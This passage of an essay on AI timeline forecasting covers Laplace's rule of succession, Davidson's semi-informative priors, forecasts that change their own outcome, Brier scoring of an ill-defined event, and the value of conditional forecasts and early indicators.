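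Feedback is a deeper problem, because the random walk assumes that drift doesn't depend on how far the technology has already come. If AI improves AI research, a good year raises the growth rate of every later year, and errors compound instead of adding up. Some trends in Farmer and Lafond's test did break, but the breaks were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts. However, none of the technologies they tested carried out the research that improved it, so their past errors can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be for a technology that does.

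### Forecasting from ignorance

A forecaster who trusts neither trends nor experts can still base a forecast on how much time has passed without the event. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event when all one knows is how often it has happened so far. He assumed that every success rate, from never to always, was equally likely. After n trials without a success, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds.

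AI researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth meeting in 1956. If each year is one trial, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, and the chance of another failure is 71/72. The chance of failing again the year after is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. Multiplying these gives a 71/81 chance of failing in all ten years, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

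| By the end of | Chance under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% |
| 2030 | 5% |
| 2036 | 12% |
| 2050 | 25% |
| 2097 | 50% |

Under Laplace's rule, the median wait is always about as long as the time already spent, because the yearly chance of success is unknown and each failure is evidence that the task is hard. If the yearly chance were fixed, the median wait would never change, and AI could remain twenty years away however much time had passed.

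If applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given an even chance of success in the first year, which is clearly too high. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, dealt with this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) by choosing the first-year chance, p, separately. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 1/p), which is the same as Laplace's rule if p is one half. Davidson chose a p of around 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research efforts had succeeded.

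He also questioned whether each year should count equally. AI research now involves far more people and computing than in 1956, so a year today may count for many early years. He therefore tried versions in which a trial is a certain amount of research or computing. The table shows how much both choices matter. In the last column, the next ten years contain as much research as the previous seventy, so they count as seventy trials.

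| First-year chance | Success within ten years, one trial a year | Success within ten years, seventy trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% |

Davidson combined several versions and arrived at a chance of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The result also depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only with the neural networks of 2012 counts 14 failures instead of 70, and Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance within ten years.

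These calculations leave out what AI can already do, so they are a starting point for asking how strong the other evidence has to be. To move from Laplace's 1 in 72 for the coming year to Christiano's 1 in 3, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 35 times as likely if the event will happen within the year as if it won't. Christiano needs even stronger evidence because he was forecasting superintelligence, which is a higher bar. People who accept both METR's doubling and the large labour uplift that Cotra inferred from it may think they have such evidence, but those who suspect that extra computers explain much of the speed-up do not.

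### Forecasts that change the date

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI can affect what it predicts. If companies expect human-level AI soon, they buy more computers and hire more researchers, which may make it arrive earlier. Chipmakers similarly came to use Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, as a timetable for planning their factories.

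In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini build a historical critique around this effect. They argue that disputes over AI's future rest less on technical facts than on beliefs about how history works. They found that people were extending curves to infinity well before the computer. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth in coal extraction, and by 1909 he had extended it to human thought, which he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

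Forecasters who fit curves that level off have also been wrong. Modis, who used an S-curve to argue that change would slow down, also used one to predict that internet use would stabilise at about 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States.

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes AI will transform society must show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history's long-run pattern will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is too much to require of someone who forecasts only a date for human-level AI, because growth has to last only until then. Fisher and Severini are harder to answer when they write that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. But belief can only bring forward something that is possible, and alchemists never made gold even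 though rulers paid them for centuries.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. McDonough points out that Marx helped defeat his own prediction of revolution, because factory owners and governments could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and reform it. The AI Futures Project would like something similar to happen to its date of 2027, since it published the forecast with a call for a pause.

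This doesn't necessarily make a correct public forecast impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who also predicted early dates for AI, showed that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it, by working out the reaction in advance. The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 if investors expected it in 2060, and that it would arrive half a year sooner for each year sooner they expected it. A forecaster whom investors believe will be wrong if she publishes 2050, because the AI will then arrive in 2045, but right if she publishes 2040.

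Simon's solution requires people to react gradually. Suppose instead that AI would arrive in 2028 if left alone, and that governments will impose a five-year ban only if the accepted forecast is earlier than 2030. Any forecast earlier than 2030 then delays the AI until 2033, while a forecast of 2030 or later lets it arrive in 2028, so no single published date can come true. The forecaster can still be correct by publishing two conditional dates, 2028 without a ban and 2033 with one.

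### Scoring an event that nobody has defined

Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A 90% forecast of "the singularity by the end of 2026" would score 0.01 by the standard of Stripe's founders, which counts the event as having happened, and 0.81 by Kokotajlo's, which doesn't.

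Fisher and Severini doubt that closer study would settle such cases. Computers have long surpassed people at many demanding calculations without anyone calling them intelligent, and the two conclude that recognising intelligence depends partly on the observer's beliefs. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about something other than intelligence, but every substitute changes the question. The four tests on Metaculus leave out most jobs, and answers to the 2022 tournament's question about what Nick Bostrom would say were partly forecasts about Bostrom. Forecasters who keep the question vague are harder to prove wrong but tell their readers less. Rescher considered this trade-off between detail and security a general rule, and compared it to guessing a tree's height, where a wider range is always safer.

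Even a well-defined event is a weak test of forecasters if it can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 and another gives 10%. An onlooker who found them equally credible should be 83% confident that the first has the better model if the event happens, but only 64% confident that the second does if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 20% likely happen a fifth of the time.

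### What forecasters can still offer

Forecasters can still give a range of dates despite these arguments. Farmer and Lafond's approach suggests basing its width on how far off similar forecasts have been when made equally far ahead. The range for AI should be wider than their formula gives, because the threshold is uncertain and feedback could change the trend. The range can be informative without covering every possible date. For example, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that the date falls within the next two years is giving very different advice from one who gives a 50% chance.

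Even Popper's argument does not rule out conditional dates. He objected only to unconditional prophecy, and accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials can use them to judge policies. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance cannot tell whether a new policy would raise or lower that chance, but could estimate this by comparing forecasts made with and without the policy.

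Early indicators are most useful when forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should stop assuming a long wait if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since GPT-6 Astra already completes about half the tasks that take a person a working week. The second matters more, but only AI companies can measure it well, and each has reasons not to publish the figure unless its rivals do.

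Forecasters can also commit to predictions for the next year or two. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said no robot would put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said programs, which then scored 50% to 60% on a test of common-sense language questions, would not reach 80%. Within months a new program scored close to 70%. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 should likewise be able to name something that AI cannot do today and will do by the summer.
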